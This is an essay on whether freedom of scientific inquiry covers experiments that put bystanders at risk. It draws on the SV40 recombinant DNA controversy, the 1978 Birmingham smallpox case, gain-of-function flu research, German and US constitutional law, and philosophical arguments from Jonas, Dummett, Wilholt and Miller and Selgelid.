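# Whether freedom of scientific inquiry extends to experiments that endanger third parties

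## What freedom of inquiry means and who counts as a third party

Freedom of scientific inquiry means being free to choose questions, investigate them and report the answers without interference. Many constitutions and human rights treaties guarantee it in some form, and hardly anyone objects to it when the investigation consists of reading, calculating or looking through a telescope. Experiments are a harder case because the experimenter intervenes in the world to learn from the results, which can include injury to people who have no part in the research.

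In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the laboratory of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, began work that raised this problem. She was studying the tumour virus SV40 and proposed to join its DNA to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy) and put the product into *Escherichia coli*, a standard laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut (Yi, 2025). The magazine Distillations reports that in the summer of 1971, during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Mertz discussed the plan with the cancer researcher Robert Pollack. Pollack telephoned Stanford to object. SV40 seemed harmless in monkeys, but it caused tumours in mice and hamsters and had turned cultures of human cells cancerous. Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* described the fear that altered bacteria would escape, settle in people's intestines and multiply there.

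Berg at first saw no reason for alarm. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he knew that countless laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects, and that some early batches of oral polio vaccine had contained it by accident, with no apparent harm. He thought the experiment safe and also extremely important. He dropped it all the same. (Accounts differ on what exactly he dropped. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* has it that Berg never meant to place the joined DNA in bacteria deliberately, and that Pollack worried about its getting into *E. coli* cultures and endangering laboratory workers.)

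Berg gave up the experiment voluntarily, so the case does not settle whether his freedom to investigate covered it, or whether anyone would have had the right to stop him if he had stood by his first judgement and gone ahead. Almost everyone has *E. coli* in their intestines, and these people had not joined his study or agreed to any risk from it.

### Four activities under one name

The question is difficult partly because "inquiry" covers several activities that endanger people in different ways. Berg was thinking when he wondered whether a monkey virus could carry bacterial genes into a human cell. Mertz was communicating when she described the plan to Pollack, and a journal article would also have been communication. Putting the DNA into bacteria would have been experimenting. A company that later used the method to make a drug would have been applying the results.

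Thinking by itself does not injure third parties, and communicating can injure them only through what someone else does with the information. An experiment can injure them directly. An escaped bacterium would have colonised people whether or not Berg published his results or learned anything from the experiment. Applying results also acts on the world directly, but by then someone has usually gathered some evidence about the effects. Researchers run an experiment because they lack that evidence, so their estimate of the danger may be poor just when they need it.

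The line between inquiry and action is sometimes unclear. For example, a field trial that releases genetically modified insects both tests an idea and changes a neighbourhood. It counts here as an experiment to the extent that people run it to learn.

International human rights law already protects some parts of scientific work more strongly than others. *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' interpretation of the main treaty on those rights, distinguishes the process of doing science from the knowledge and applications it produces. The Committee accepts limits on applications to keep products safe, and accepts that limits on the research process can be necessary, particularly to protect the people involved in a study. It holds that scientists have, in principle, a right to publish their results, and it requires strict justification from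 any state that restricts the content of research. A government therefore needs a much stronger justification for banning a research topic than for requiring a safer laboratory.

### Who bears the risk

Researchers choose the work, though students and technicians may have less choice, and they usually know more than anyone else about its dangers. Research subjects are the people whom researchers study directly, and the rules normally require their consent. A third party, or bystander, is anyone else whom the research puts at risk.

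In a human challenge study, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or a vaccine. The volunteers hear about the risks and can refuse. But a volunteer may infect other people, who, as *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* points out, may infect many more. These third parties are hard to ask for consent because no list of them exists before the study starts.

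Someone who works near an experiment but takes no part in it can be a third party. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham Medical School, died of smallpox. An official inquiry concluded that she had caught a strain grown in a research laboratory on the floor below her workplace, probably through a service duct. Expert witnesses later disputed the airborne route, and a court acquitted the university of breaching safety law. On the inquiry's account, Parker was a third party because the laboratory's virus infected her and she had no role in studying it.

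Some HIV studies ask participants to stop their treatment for a time, which can put their sexual partners at risk of infection. One proposal was to designate partners in stable relationships as "study participants" so that the rules for participants would protect them. *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* rejects this because the researchers neither study the partners nor collect information about them, and being put at risk by someone else's participation is different from taking part. It argues that the partners should be protected without being classified as subjects. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to other third parties, such as the residents of a city with a laboratory on its outskirts, who are not enrolled in the laboratory's experiments.

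The distinction matters in practice because research-ethics rules developed around subjects. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that the US federal research regulations mention only obligations to minimise risks to subjects, and that some writers have questioned whether ethics boards should consider third parties at all. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, notes that current US standards set no specific limit on the risks a study may impose on nonparticipants and do not require their consent. Other laws, such as those on laboratory safety, may still protect nonparticipants, but research ethics gives them less protection than it gives subjects.

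### What kind of freedom, and what kind of right

Freedom from interference obliges others to leave the researcher alone, while a claim to support obliges somebody to pay for the research. Legal texts often combine the two. The Greek constitution, for example, declares research free and in the same sentence obliges the state to promote it. The two are still separate demands, which the UN Committee distinguishes as "freedoms" and "entitlements".

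An American case from 2014 shows the difference. The government paused federal funding for studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. As Ram (2017), in *Science as Speech*, stresses, it stopped only the work it was paying for and asked everyone else to suspend similar work voluntarily. That is a funding condition, a limit on what public money may support. A virologist with private money could lawfully have carried on. Someone who objects to a funding condition therefore needs an argument about what the public owes to science, and an argument about being left alone will not supply it. (In practice the gap narrows as experiments get more expensive, since a researcher without the money cannot use the permission.)

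Moral rights also differ from legal rights. Galileo had no legal right to defend conclusions that Church authorities condemned, but most people now think he had a moral one. Similarly, US research-ethics rules don't cover bystanders, but that does not show that endangering them is acceptable. Kumm (2024), in *Academic Freedom in Liberal Constitutional Democracies*, likewise looks for the "moral point" of academic freedom and leaves aside where particular legal systems draw its boundaries. Academic freedom differs slightly from the freedom of science in who can claim it. Kinzelbach explains in *The Freedom of Science and Academic Freedom* that UNESCO recommends academic freedom for people who teach in higher education, while human rights law protects scientific research more generally. The freedom at issue here is therefore not limited to professors, and the UN Committee even counts "citizen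 science", research by ordinary people, as part of doing science.

Moral arguments about dangerous conduct usually start from the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). It allows society to restrict a person's conduct against his will only to prevent harm to others. Under this principle, a danger to strangers might have justified forcing Berg to stop, but a danger to Berg alone would not have, nor would other people's distaste for mixing the genes of different species.

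Under the harm principle, harm to others is necessary to justify interference but not sufficient. The principle is also about harm, while most hazardous experiments impose only a risk of harm, and some risk to outsiders is nearly unavoidable. Steel observes that essentially any clinical trial burdens nonparticipants, if only with heavier traffic and scarcer parking around the study site. A rule against all such effects would end medical research, so anyone who relies on the harm principle has to specify how much risk is too much.

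### What the legal texts provide

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights begins, "The arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint." The official explanations, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 13*, derive this right from freedom of thought and expression and subject it to the limitations that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights authorises. These include limits to protect public safety, health and the rights of others. The explanations do not have the force of law, but they are the accepted aid to interpreting the Charter.

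Article 5(3) of the German Basic Law reads: "Arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free." Article 5(2) makes freedom of expression and of the press subject to the general laws, but Article 5(3) has no matching clause for research. The limits on freedom of research therefore have to come from elsewhere in the constitution, such as other people's right to life and physical integrity.

Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires states to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The UN Committee interprets this freedom broadly, to include researchers' ability to define their aims and methods, so it covers experiments. The Committee allows a state to restrict the freedom if the restriction has a basis in law, promotes the general welfare in a democratic society, is compatible with the nature of the right, and is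 the least restrictive of the workable means. It applies the precautionary principle (acting against possible serious harm before science has fully established it) more broadly to the use of results than to research itself. But where research is controversial, it wants the risks made public so that society can decide by open deliberation whether they are acceptable. This is the closest that the three provisions and their official interpretations come to giving third parties a say, but that say belongs to society as a whole, and the particular person at risk has no veto.

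The United States has no comparable text, and its courts have long left the matter unsettled. Delgado (1983) thought it virtually certain that a court would soon test a scientist's right to pursue controversial research, and cited the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's prediction of a Supreme Court decision within ten years. *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science* (2009) reported that the Court had still never directly addressed whether the Constitution guarantees a right to conduct research. It suggests that judges should ask whether a restriction really affects fundamental individual rights or mainly concerns general social welfare, which in a democracy is for elected representatives and their delegates to decide. Ram would give judges a larger role, with constitutional scrutiny whenever the government regulates inquiry to suppress the production of knowledge.

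### The argument for protecting dangerous experiments

The case for extending the freedom to experiments like the one Mertz planned comes down to a short argument:

1. People have a right to inquire without interference.
2. Experimenting is part of inquiring.
3. So people have a right to experiment without interference, even when the experiment endangers others.

Few people deny outright that there is a right to inquire, but people disagree about its source, which affects how far it extends. On an intrinsic justification, the freedom is valuable or owed in itself, whatever it produces. An instrumental justification rests on the good that inquiry produces, such as knowledge or better health, so anyone who relies on it must also count harms such as an epidemic against the freedom.

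Critics dispute whether the right to free inquiry covers experiments, even though experimenting seems an obvious part of science. As Ram acknowledges, American free-speech doctrine ordinarily protects expression but not "nonexpressive conduct", and handling bacteria looks a lot like conduct. She replies that experimentation is one of the main ways people produce knowledge, and that a freedom to discuss ideas would be worth little if the state could prevent anyone from discovering them.

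One can also accept both premises and reject the conclusion. People have a right to travel, and driving is a way of travelling, but no one infers a right to drive through a crowd. The phrase "a right to inquire without interference" is ambiguous. If it means that nobody may ever interfere, the conclusion follows, but the premise is far stronger than the harm principle or the official readings of the Charter and the Covenant support. If it means only that interference needs a good justification, the premise is plausible, but it implies only that interfering with dangerous experiments needs a good justification too. Danger to strangers is an obvious candidate. The dispute is then about how large the danger must be, how well anyone can estimate it, what the knowledge is worth, and who decides.

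Most defenders of a hazardous experiment probably make that more modest argument. According to Time, Berg first answered Pollack by saying that the experiment was safe and worth doing. He did not claim a right to endanger people for the sake of knowledge. The two scientists therefore disagreed about the facts, and it remained open whether Berg's own judgment of them should have been enough.

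## Thinking, publishing and experimenting

Experimenting is plainly part of scientific inquiry. But the argument for protecting dangerous experiments works only if experimenting has the same protection as thinking and publishing, and being part of a protected activity doesn't guarantee that. For example, raising money is part of running a newspaper, yet freedom of the press doesn't protect a publisher who raises it by fraud.

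American writers have mostly argued about whether freedom of speech covers experiments at all. German constitutional law protects experiments as part of the freedom of science but allows limits on that freedom to protect other people's safety. Under either approach, a government may stop an experiment that would endanger a town. The approaches differ mainly in how much the government has to explain its decision.

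### The experiment as an act

In *Freedom of Scientific Inquiry and the Public Interest* (1976), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that an experiment is conduct. He thought the old freedom of inquiry relied on a separation between knowing and doing. An ancient astronomer watched the planets without changing them, so his freedom was a freedom to think, and his thinking hurt nobody. Modern scientists heat, split, breed and infect things to see what happens, so they act on the world before anyone applies the results. Jonas concluded that scientists cannot claim for these actions the immunity that a free society gives to thought.

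How much this matters depends on the experiment. *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (Jonas, 1976), an essay from 1969, contrasts artificial, systematic experiment with the experience that people gain naturally, and notes how effective physical science has found such experiment for studying inanimate nature. Much of that work uses small stand-ins, such as a ball on a ramp for falling bodies in general, and what happens to the ball doesn't affect anyone outside the room. The conduct argument is stronger when the material can leave the room and multiply, as a virus can, or when researchers have to use the real thing, as in a full-scale nuclear test.

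The biologist Sinsheimer made a similar historical point in *An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, writing that people could readily champion full freedom of inquiry when knowledge was limited and technology weak. If that is right, the traditional freedom depended partly on how little damage an investigator could do. Sinsheimer also thought that anyone who wants to restrain inquiry should fully justify doing so, and he knew that it was close to heresy for a scientist even to raise the matter.

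In *Ought Research to be Unrestricted?* (1981), Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language and logic, instead distinguished freedom to enquire from freedom to communicate results. He argued that scientists must be able to talk to one another, or progress suffers, but that this alone gives them no freedom to announce their conclusions to the public. He thought this freedom might come from a general principle of free speech, or from the right of all members of a society to the knowledge it has gained, especially at public expense. He denied that it came from any superior rationality of scientists.

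On this view, the freedom to publish and the freedom to experiment have different grounds, and a government could respect one while restricting the other. It could allow a weapons experiment but keep the results secret, or forbid the experiment but let people publish anything about it. Establishing a right to publish therefore doesn't establish a right to experiment.

Dummett worried mainly about what people do with results. His most striking example was nuclear weapons, and he was willing to assume that the net practical effects of research would be disastrous. He thought adequate safeguards were impossible, but that fairly independent bodies controlling state funding might discourage the lines of work that looked most malign. All of this would apply equally to a discovery made with pencil and paper. Jonas's argument bears more directly on bystanders because it concerns harm that an experiment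 can do before anyone uses the results.

Even if an experiment is conduct, it may still deserve protection. Printing a pamphlet is conduct too, and free societies protect it. So a defender of experiments can accept everything Jonas says about learning by acting and still argue that some actions deserve protection because speech depends on them.

### Whether a right to publish includes a right to find out

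In *Scientist's Right to Research*, the American law professor Robertson (1978) gave this reply its standard legal form. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and the press, and Robertson argued that it must also protect the research that gives scientists something to say. Otherwise a government that disliked a conclusion could prevent its publication by outlawing the experiment.

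This is a serious worry because a chemist who is forbidden to run a reaction can often only guess at the outcome, while a political commentator who loses one source can usually find another. Suppression at this stage is also hard to detect, since nobody knows what a forbidden experiment would have found, whereas at least someone knows what was in an article that a censor seized.

The marketplace theory of the First Amendment holds that truth is most likely to emerge when ideas compete freely. In *Experimentation and the Marketplace Theory of the First Amendment*, Francione (1987) denied that a case for the free exchange of ideas is also a case for a right to experiment. One difficulty with basing such a right on free speech is that almost any action can supply material for speech. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a man wanted a passport valid for Cuba so that he could become a better-informed citizen.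 The Supreme Court ruled against him, observing that people have no right to wander into the White House, even though keeping them out reduces what they can learn about their government.

Even if the whole purpose of an experiment is to produce knowledge, that does little to justify endangering third parties. A researcher who infects unwilling people also does so to produce knowledge, and may well get publishable results, but nobody thinks that free speech overrides the subjects' refusal. If the need for findings cannot override the claims of people in a study, it is hard to see how it could override those of people outside it.

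Robertson's argument still has some merit. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court accepted that press freedom would mean little without some protection for seeking out news, but it required the reporters in that case to testify before grand juries like anyone else. The sensible reading is probably that gathering information deserves some protection, but doesn't exempt people from laws that apply to everyone and have purposes unrelated to what the gatherers might learn.

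McDonald (2005), in *Government Regulation or Other "Abridgements" of Scientific Research*, came to roughly this position after examining the text of the Constitution, its history, the precedents and American political values. He found no First Amendment right to research as such, but argued that courts should scrutinise rules that directly restrict scientific expression. Rules about the physical side of research are far more common, and the First Amendment offers no direct protection against them, though some incidentally burden expression enough to require a court's attention. McDonald also concluded that free inquiry is not so deep a tradition that it merits a constitutional right of its own, though Americans have respected the ideal for much of the past century.

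McDonald notes that no constitutional protection is absolute, and that this one would only entitle a scientist to have a court examine the government's purpose and its choice of means. That examination can be lenient or strict. James Weinstein explains in *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science* that under the most lenient test a law need only be rationally related to a legitimate interest, and that laws almost never fail it. He also discusses D. R. Irwin, who would have courts apply strict scrutiny, a far more demanding test, to a ban on human cloning, but who expects the ban to survive. Weinstein doubts that a test with that result is really strict. Most safety rules might therefore remain in force even if Robertson's side won.

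Voters can also create a right to experiment that doesn't depend on freedom of speech. California's voters did so in November 2004 with Proposition 71, which established a state constitutional right to conduct stem cell research. But Keane notes in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research* that no state can protect researchers from a federal ban. To challenge one, researchers would need an argument from the US Constitution, which would again raise the question of whether experiments are protected as speech.

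### Rules against danger and rules against conclusions

Robertson worries about a government that bans an experiment because it does not want people to know the answer. Requiring researchers to keep a virus in a sealed laboratory is different, even if some cannot afford the laboratory and have to give up. The requirement is there because the virus might escape, and it would be just as necessary if the work taught nobody anything.

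Ram builds her account on this difference. She finds unhelpful both the comparison with expressive acts, such as burning a flag in protest, and Robertson's idea of research as a necessary precursor to speech. Her own test is whether the government means to suppress knowledge. This test does not require deciding whether laboratory work is a kind of speech, and it leaves ordinary safety law in place.

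Sometimes it is easy to tell whether a restriction on research is meant to prevent physical danger. Ram mentions federal funding bans that affected gun-violence research at the main US public health agency for about twenty years. Physical danger cannot have been the reason for these bans, because counting shootings endangers nobody. A ventilation standard for every laboratory that handles a toxic gas, by contrast, is clearly meant to protect people from the gas.

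The test is harder to apply when officials have both motives. They rarely admit to wanting a conclusion suppressed, and a legislature of several hundred people may not have any single motive. Some evidence doesn't depend on reading minds:

- Does the rule cover the same physical act when people do it for other reasons? A containment rule that binds vaccine manufacturers as well as researchers is probably about the virus.
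- Would officials allow the study if someone removed the danger? A safety regulator should welcome a weakened strain or a better-sealed room. An official who still objects must be objecting to something else.
- Would the harm occur if nobody ever read the results? An escaped virus infects people whatever the journals print.

None of this is conclusive. For example, a rule that applies only to researchers may have been made in good faith, because they handle unfamiliar organisms more often than manufacturers do.

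American employment law has a test for mixed motives. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to rehire a teacher, partly because he had told a radio station about a school memorandum and partly because of his behaviour at work. The Supreme Court held that once a teacher shows that protected speech was a motivating factor, the board must show that it would have made the same decision without it. Courts could apply the same test to a rule restricting research by asking whether the government would have adopted it on safety grounds alone.

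Suppose an agency bans experiments that make bird flu spread between mammals because the virus could escape and the published method could help a terrorist. If the agency would allow the work in a laboratory from which nothing could escape, the ban is a safety rule and officials can assess it like any other. If the agency would still refuse, the danger of escape cannot justify the whole ban. The agency then has to defend the rest as a restriction on knowledge, by showing that misuse is a real prospect and that withholding a few details would not be enough.

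Fear of misuse is awkward for any motive test because the aim is safety and the method is to keep people ignorant. Ram's wording covers it, since the government is trying to prevent the production of knowledge, and that seems right. Scrutiny is not a prohibition, and a government with good evidence of a threat can pass it. A government with only a vague unease should not be able to stop a line of research by mentioning terrorism. (Whether a licence requirement amounts to censorship is a separate matter, since a licensing board can act from either motive.)

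Weinstein's distinction between individual rights and general welfare is also relevant to these cases. A rule on laboratory containment looks like a matter of welfare, while a ban on research that might embarrass the government looks like an attack on citizens' ability to govern themselves. The distinction helps to decide whether judges or legislators should have the last word, but someone must still find out the real purpose of a restriction. It also understates the bystanders' claim if their safety counts only as general welfare. A person who might catch an escaped virus has an individual right not to be injured, even if an elected majority approved of the experiment.

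### The German approach

The German state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged parts of the federal Genetic Engineering Act, which regulates the release of genetically modified organisms. It argued that liability for the spread of modified crops would make release experiments much harder, if not impossible, for research institutions. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010) upheld every disputed provision.

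The Court held that academic freedom covers choosing research questions and methods and also carrying out the research, including experiments at universities. Rules on precautions, registration and liability therefore interfere with that freedom, and the state has to justify them. The Court found them justified by other interests that the constitution protects: human life and health, property, the freedom to practise an occupation, and the natural environment.

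Anyone carrying out an authorised release had to notify a federal office at least three working days beforehand, and the public could look up the organism, its altered traits and the site online. The Court thought this was a small burden on research. The liability rules were stricter. A neighbour could claim compensation from researchers, as from commercial growers, without proving fault. If researchers released an organism that had no marketing approval, even traces at the limit of detection on the neighbour's land could be enough for a claim.

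In the researchers' favor, the Court counted the public value of research into modified plants, including research on their risks, and repeated its older view that scholarship serves society best when it is free from considerations of usefulness and political expediency. But it also observed that research before market approval may be especially risky, because nobody yet knows how the organism behaves and it may be impossible to recover once it is in the environment. The Court objected to a liability fund that included state money because the public would then bear the harm and growers would lose an incentive to avoid it. In its view, the costs should fall on those who cause the interference, not on uninvolved third parties.

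The approach also protects researchers from interference by private parties. Opponents of genetic engineering had repeatedly obstructed trials, and the Court said that the state must protect freedom of research when third parties interfere with it. If experiments had no special protection, researchers would have to rely on the ordinary law on trespass and damage.

The judgment's obvious weakness is how much it leaves to the legislature. The Federal Constitutional Court's press summary, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), stresses the legislature's broad discretion and its particular duty of care while the long-term consequences of genetic engineering remain unclear. Bickenbach (2011), a German legal commentator, argues that we can measure what the judgment means for freedom of science only by looking at how freedom, ignorance and the burden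 of justification are connected. When nobody knows whether an organism is harmful, whoever has to prove that it is or isn't will usually lose. A government that may restrict research because the facts are uncertain can restrict a good deal of it, since scientists mostly study what is uncertain.

Even so, the German approach describes the problem better than denying that research freedom covers experiments. Würtenberger and Tanneberger, in *Biosicherheit und Forschungsfreiheit*, observe that because the German constitution sets no express limits on research freedom, it is tempting to read its scope narrowly. A court that did so could say that a dangerous experiment is not really research, and would then never have to explain why stopping it was necessary. If the freedom covers the experiment, whoever restricts it has to name the danger and show that the restriction fits it. A blanket ban on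 field trials, including trials of sterile plants, would be much harder to defend under that requirement than under the lenient American test.

### Four cases

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, worked out in his head that neutrons might set off a chain reaction and release nuclear energy. The idea later had major consequences, but thinking of it put nobody at risk. Szilard regarded communication as the dangerous step and assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team tested the idea with a working reactor under the stands of a sports field in Chicago. A serious mistake could have harmed people in the surrounding city, who knew nothing about the experiment.

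In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu published a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the American milk supply. Running the model endangered no one, and in this respect a simulation is like thinking, which helps to explain why US policy on dangerous pathogens has exempted purely computational biology. But according to Weinstein, the federal government asked the journal not to publish the article. The journal delayed it, then concluded that a terrorist could already find everything useful in it through a simple web search. The article also criticised the milk industry's lack of security, so suppressing it would have kept a contribution out of public debate.

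A simulation counts as thinking only while its effects stay inside the computer. If the same program controlled the valves of a working dairy, running it would be an experiment on the dairy's customers. A rule about simulations should therefore depend on what the program is connected to.

Research teams in the United States and the Netherlands made strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread easily between ferrets, which catch the same flu viruses as people. In December 2011, a US government advisory board asked *Nature* and *Science* to withhold some of the details. Ram describes how the board reversed itself after a 60-day moratorium and an international summit, and the journals published the papers in full. The experiments were already over, so containment was no longer the issue, and any further danger depended on a reader choosing to repeat the work.

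Weinstein distinguishes speech that persuades people from speech that facilitates what they do, and instructions for creating a hazard are the second kind. Such instructions are still speech, and Ram has no doubt that a ban before publication would face serious constitutional scrutiny. Weinstein notes that Eugene Volokh, another American legal scholar, would protect the search for scientific truth as strongly as political speech. The courts have given little guidance. When the government restricted the posting of encryption software, a panel of appeal judges ruled two to one that the rule was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government changed the rule before the rehearing. Encryption code is an especially hard case because a person can read it and a machine can run it.

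Publishing the method and running the experiment need separate justifications. A strong right to publish the ferret results would not show that anyone had a right to make the virus, and publishing the method could be unwise even if containment had been flawless.

In a field release, the experiment itself reaches the neighbours. The Federal Constitutional Court recognised that the spread of a modified organism into its surroundings may be a necessary part of the study, and that its interaction with an ecosystem may be what the researchers want to understand. In such cases, a sealed greenhouse would remove the danger but also prevent the researchers from answering their question, so it doesn't help to ask whether officials would allow the same study in a safer form.

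Researchers can still approach the release gradually. Under European law's step-by-step principle, they reduce containment and increase the scale of release only when an evaluation of the previous step's effects on human health and the environment indicates that they can go on. They therefore know more before the first open trial, although some effects may appear only at full scale. Strict liability then makes whoever runs the trial pay for any remaining damage from stray genes. This works reasonably well for a farmer who can no longer sell his crop as organic, because money can make up the loss. But compensation does not remove an organism that has established itself in the wild, so German law also requires researchers to obtain authorisation before they release anything.

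## Freedom of inquiry as valuable in itself

A court that weighs an experiment against the neighbours' safety needs some idea of what the freedom to experiment is worth, which depends on why people should have it. Bayertz (2006) remarked in *Three Arguments For Scientific Freedom* that most people take the principle for granted and few have tried to justify it systematically. Some defenders hold that the freedom matters even when it produces nothing useful. They argue that respect for persons requires it, that knowledge is good in itself, or that scientists have a duty to seek the truth.

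### Respect for a person who seeks the truth

The autonomy argument starts from the value of running one's own life. The philosopher of science Wilholt (2006), in *Scientific Autonomy and Planned Research*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. People should be able to live self-determined lives.
2. A person needs knowledge to live such a life.
3. So each person has a right to acquire that knowledge.
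4. Acquiring it takes inquiry, so each person has a right to inquire.

Wilholt explains the second premise in a later article for the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2012). People need knowledge both to think sensibly about their goals and to pursue them effectively, so knowledge is a condition of freedom as well as something a free person may want. He finds the idea in the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who thought people could regard themselves as independent beings only if they were free to think and inquire. Fichte claimed a human right to investigate every possible object of thought without limit.

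This argument is persuasive for reading, thinking and observing. But suppose a virologist wants to know whether a bird virus can evolve to spread through the air, and a leak would infect the town around her laboratory. The project may be central to her life, but the townspeople also have projects, which they cannot carry out if they are ill or dead. The first premise is about people in general, so it supports their claims as well as hers.

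The virologist does not use the townspeople in the way that a researcher who infects unwilling subjects uses them. If the virus escaped, their infections would add nothing to her results, and she would be happier if the town were empty. But she does save money and time by exposing them to risk, because better containment would take more of both and a remote site would cost more still. Autonomy entitles people to spend their own resources on their own projects, but not to spend other people's money, and it is hard to see why it would entitle them to risk other people's safety.

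Nobody could live a self-determined life without imposing some risk on others, so one might object that this proves too much. We can't tell from the autonomy argument or the harm principle how much risk is acceptable. Wilholt's formulation has the same gap, since he grants the right to seek knowledge only as far as it does not conflict with other rights. Whether the virologist may go ahead then depends on what rights the townspeople have against being put at risk, which the value of her inquiry doesn't determine.

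Wilholt himself thinks the argument is of little use in modern debates about research. People have to weigh autonomy against other ideals, such as happiness, justice and solidarity. He considers it more decisive that the argument gives, at most, reasons not to hinder an individual who seeks, by his own means, knowledge that matters to his own freedom. Science today is a collective enterprise that runs on public money. He points out that public roads add to everyone's freedom of movement, yet nobody demands a freedom to build roads.

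A patient with a rare disease who tests diets on herself at her own expense is well within this limit and endangers nobody else. A particle collider is far outside it, because it takes thousands of people and a great deal of public money, and knowing the mass of a particle rarely helps anyone decide how to live.

A defender could reply that people don't lose their rights by working together. If one person may inquire, so may fifty people who pool their savings. This seems right, and it weakens Wilholt's limit for privately financed groups. But pooling cannot create a permission that none of the fifty had, such as permission to expose the neighbours to a virus. Nor does the reply give scientists who depend on grants the claim to support that they also need. (In *Scientific freedom* (2010), Wilholt relies instead on the efficient organisation of research and on citizens' need for politically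 independent knowledge.)

### Knowledge as a good in itself

In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) recalls that Marie Curie told an audience at Vassar College that scientific work must be done "for itself, for the beauty of science". Curie's main point was that scientists should not judge the work by its direct usefulness, though she added that there was always a chance it would benefit humanity, as radium had.

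The philosophers Miller and Selgelid (2007) argue in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* that research in biology, as in other fields, should be presumed morally permissible unless special considerations count against a specific kind of research. They infer this from two claims, which also open their book chapter *Experiments of Concern* (2008). The first is that knowledge of the natural world is presumably desirable in itself, as well as a means to health and long life. The second is that human freedom, including freedom of intellectual inquiry, is an intrinsic human good.

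Freedom of inquiry and knowledge are separate goods. Scientists who work under orders in a secret military laboratory may gain knowledge without being free, and a free amateur may work for years and find nothing. Banning a harmless but hopeless experiment would therefore restrict freedom without preventing any gain in knowledge. Miller and Selgelid support the claim that freedom of inquiry is valuable in itself only by remarking that everybody agrees with it. Everybody probably does agree when the inquiry is thinking and discussion, but this is less clear for dangerous experiments.

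Miller and Selgelid's conclusion is also modest, because a presumption can be overridden. They next ask which research is impermissible, and they rule out work intended to turn biological agents into weapons for use against people. They then consider a list of "experiments of concern" from the US National Research Council, which includes experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen spread more easily or let it infect new hosts.

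One of their examples is a study published in 2001. Australian scientists wanted an infectious contraceptive to control plagues of mice, and they put a gene that helps regulate the immune system into a mild mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and mice that had been vaccinated against it. The same change might make smallpox deadlier and allow it to overcome the vaccine.

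On Miller and Selgelid's premises, the knowledge the Australians gained about nature and their freedom to seek it were both good in themselves. Miller and Selgelid still regard the case as a dilemma, because somebody else might use the discovery to kill people. They mostly discuss this kind of misuse. An accidental escape raises a simpler problem, because there is no criminal to whom the researcher can pass the responsibility.

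Miller later went further, arguing in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018) that people should restrict some dangerous knowledge, or perhaps never acquire it, and that there should be a degree of "collective scientific ignorance", at least among the general population. This is compatible with the earlier premises, because an activity may be good in itself and still be a bad idea when it endangers others.

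Even if knowledge is good in itself, its value would have to override everything else for it always to outrank a stranger's claim not to be put at risk. Douglas calls this a "trump value" and argues that treating knowledge as one has implausible consequences. Society would have to move vastly more money into science, and it would support hospitals, schools and social security only as far as they helped scientific progress. Douglas is criticising the view that scientists may ignore how others will use their results, but his argument applies equally well to laboratory accidents.

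It is more plausible that knowledge is sometimes worth a small risk to strangers. People accept such risks for other things they value for their own sake. A city may restore a cathedral tower above a busy street even though a stone could fall on someone. But the possible harm from some experiments is far greater. In *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) give a range of 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths for a pandemic of airborne H5N1 flu, if it killed as large a share of the people it infected as ordinary H5N1 does. They note that the airborne strains made in laboratories were less deadly, at least to ferrets. They see no good reason to believe that the value of knowledge, even together with its social benefits, will always outweigh the harm.

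The intrinsic value of knowledge also doesn't depend on how it is obtained. If a weakened strain of a virus would give the same answer, the value of knowing that answer is no reason to use the dangerous strain. Only the extra knowledge that no safer experiment could provide, or the value of having the knowledge sooner, counts in favour of the dangerous experiment. A bystander who catches the virus may never hear of the result. Even if the knowledge is good in itself, that doesn't make it good for her, so it doesn't compensate her for the risk.

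### A duty to seek significant truths

One can also defend scientists' freedom by saying that they need it to do something they are obliged to do:

1. The proper aim of science is to discover significant truths.
2. People who become scientists take on a duty to pursue that aim.
3. They cannot carry out this duty if outsiders interfere.
4. Nobody should prevent people from carrying out their duties.
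5. So nobody should interfere with scientists' research.

Gosepath (2025), in *Academic Freedom in the Face of Tensions between Science and Morality*, supports the first and third premises. He describes discovering significant truths as the specific goal of academic research, and thinks research can hardly reach that goal without freedom from external influence. "Significant" excludes truths such as the number of grains of sand on a beach.

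The second premise needs more support, because having an aim does not by itself create a duty. The aim of chess is checkmate, but a bad player wrongs nobody. Benn (2020) argues in *Freedom of Enquiry* that social pressure against certain thoughts stunts open-mindedness and concern for truth. If people ought to have these virtues, perhaps they ought to inquire. But a virologist who turns down a dangerous experiment and admits that she doesn't know the answer shows no lack of concern for truth.

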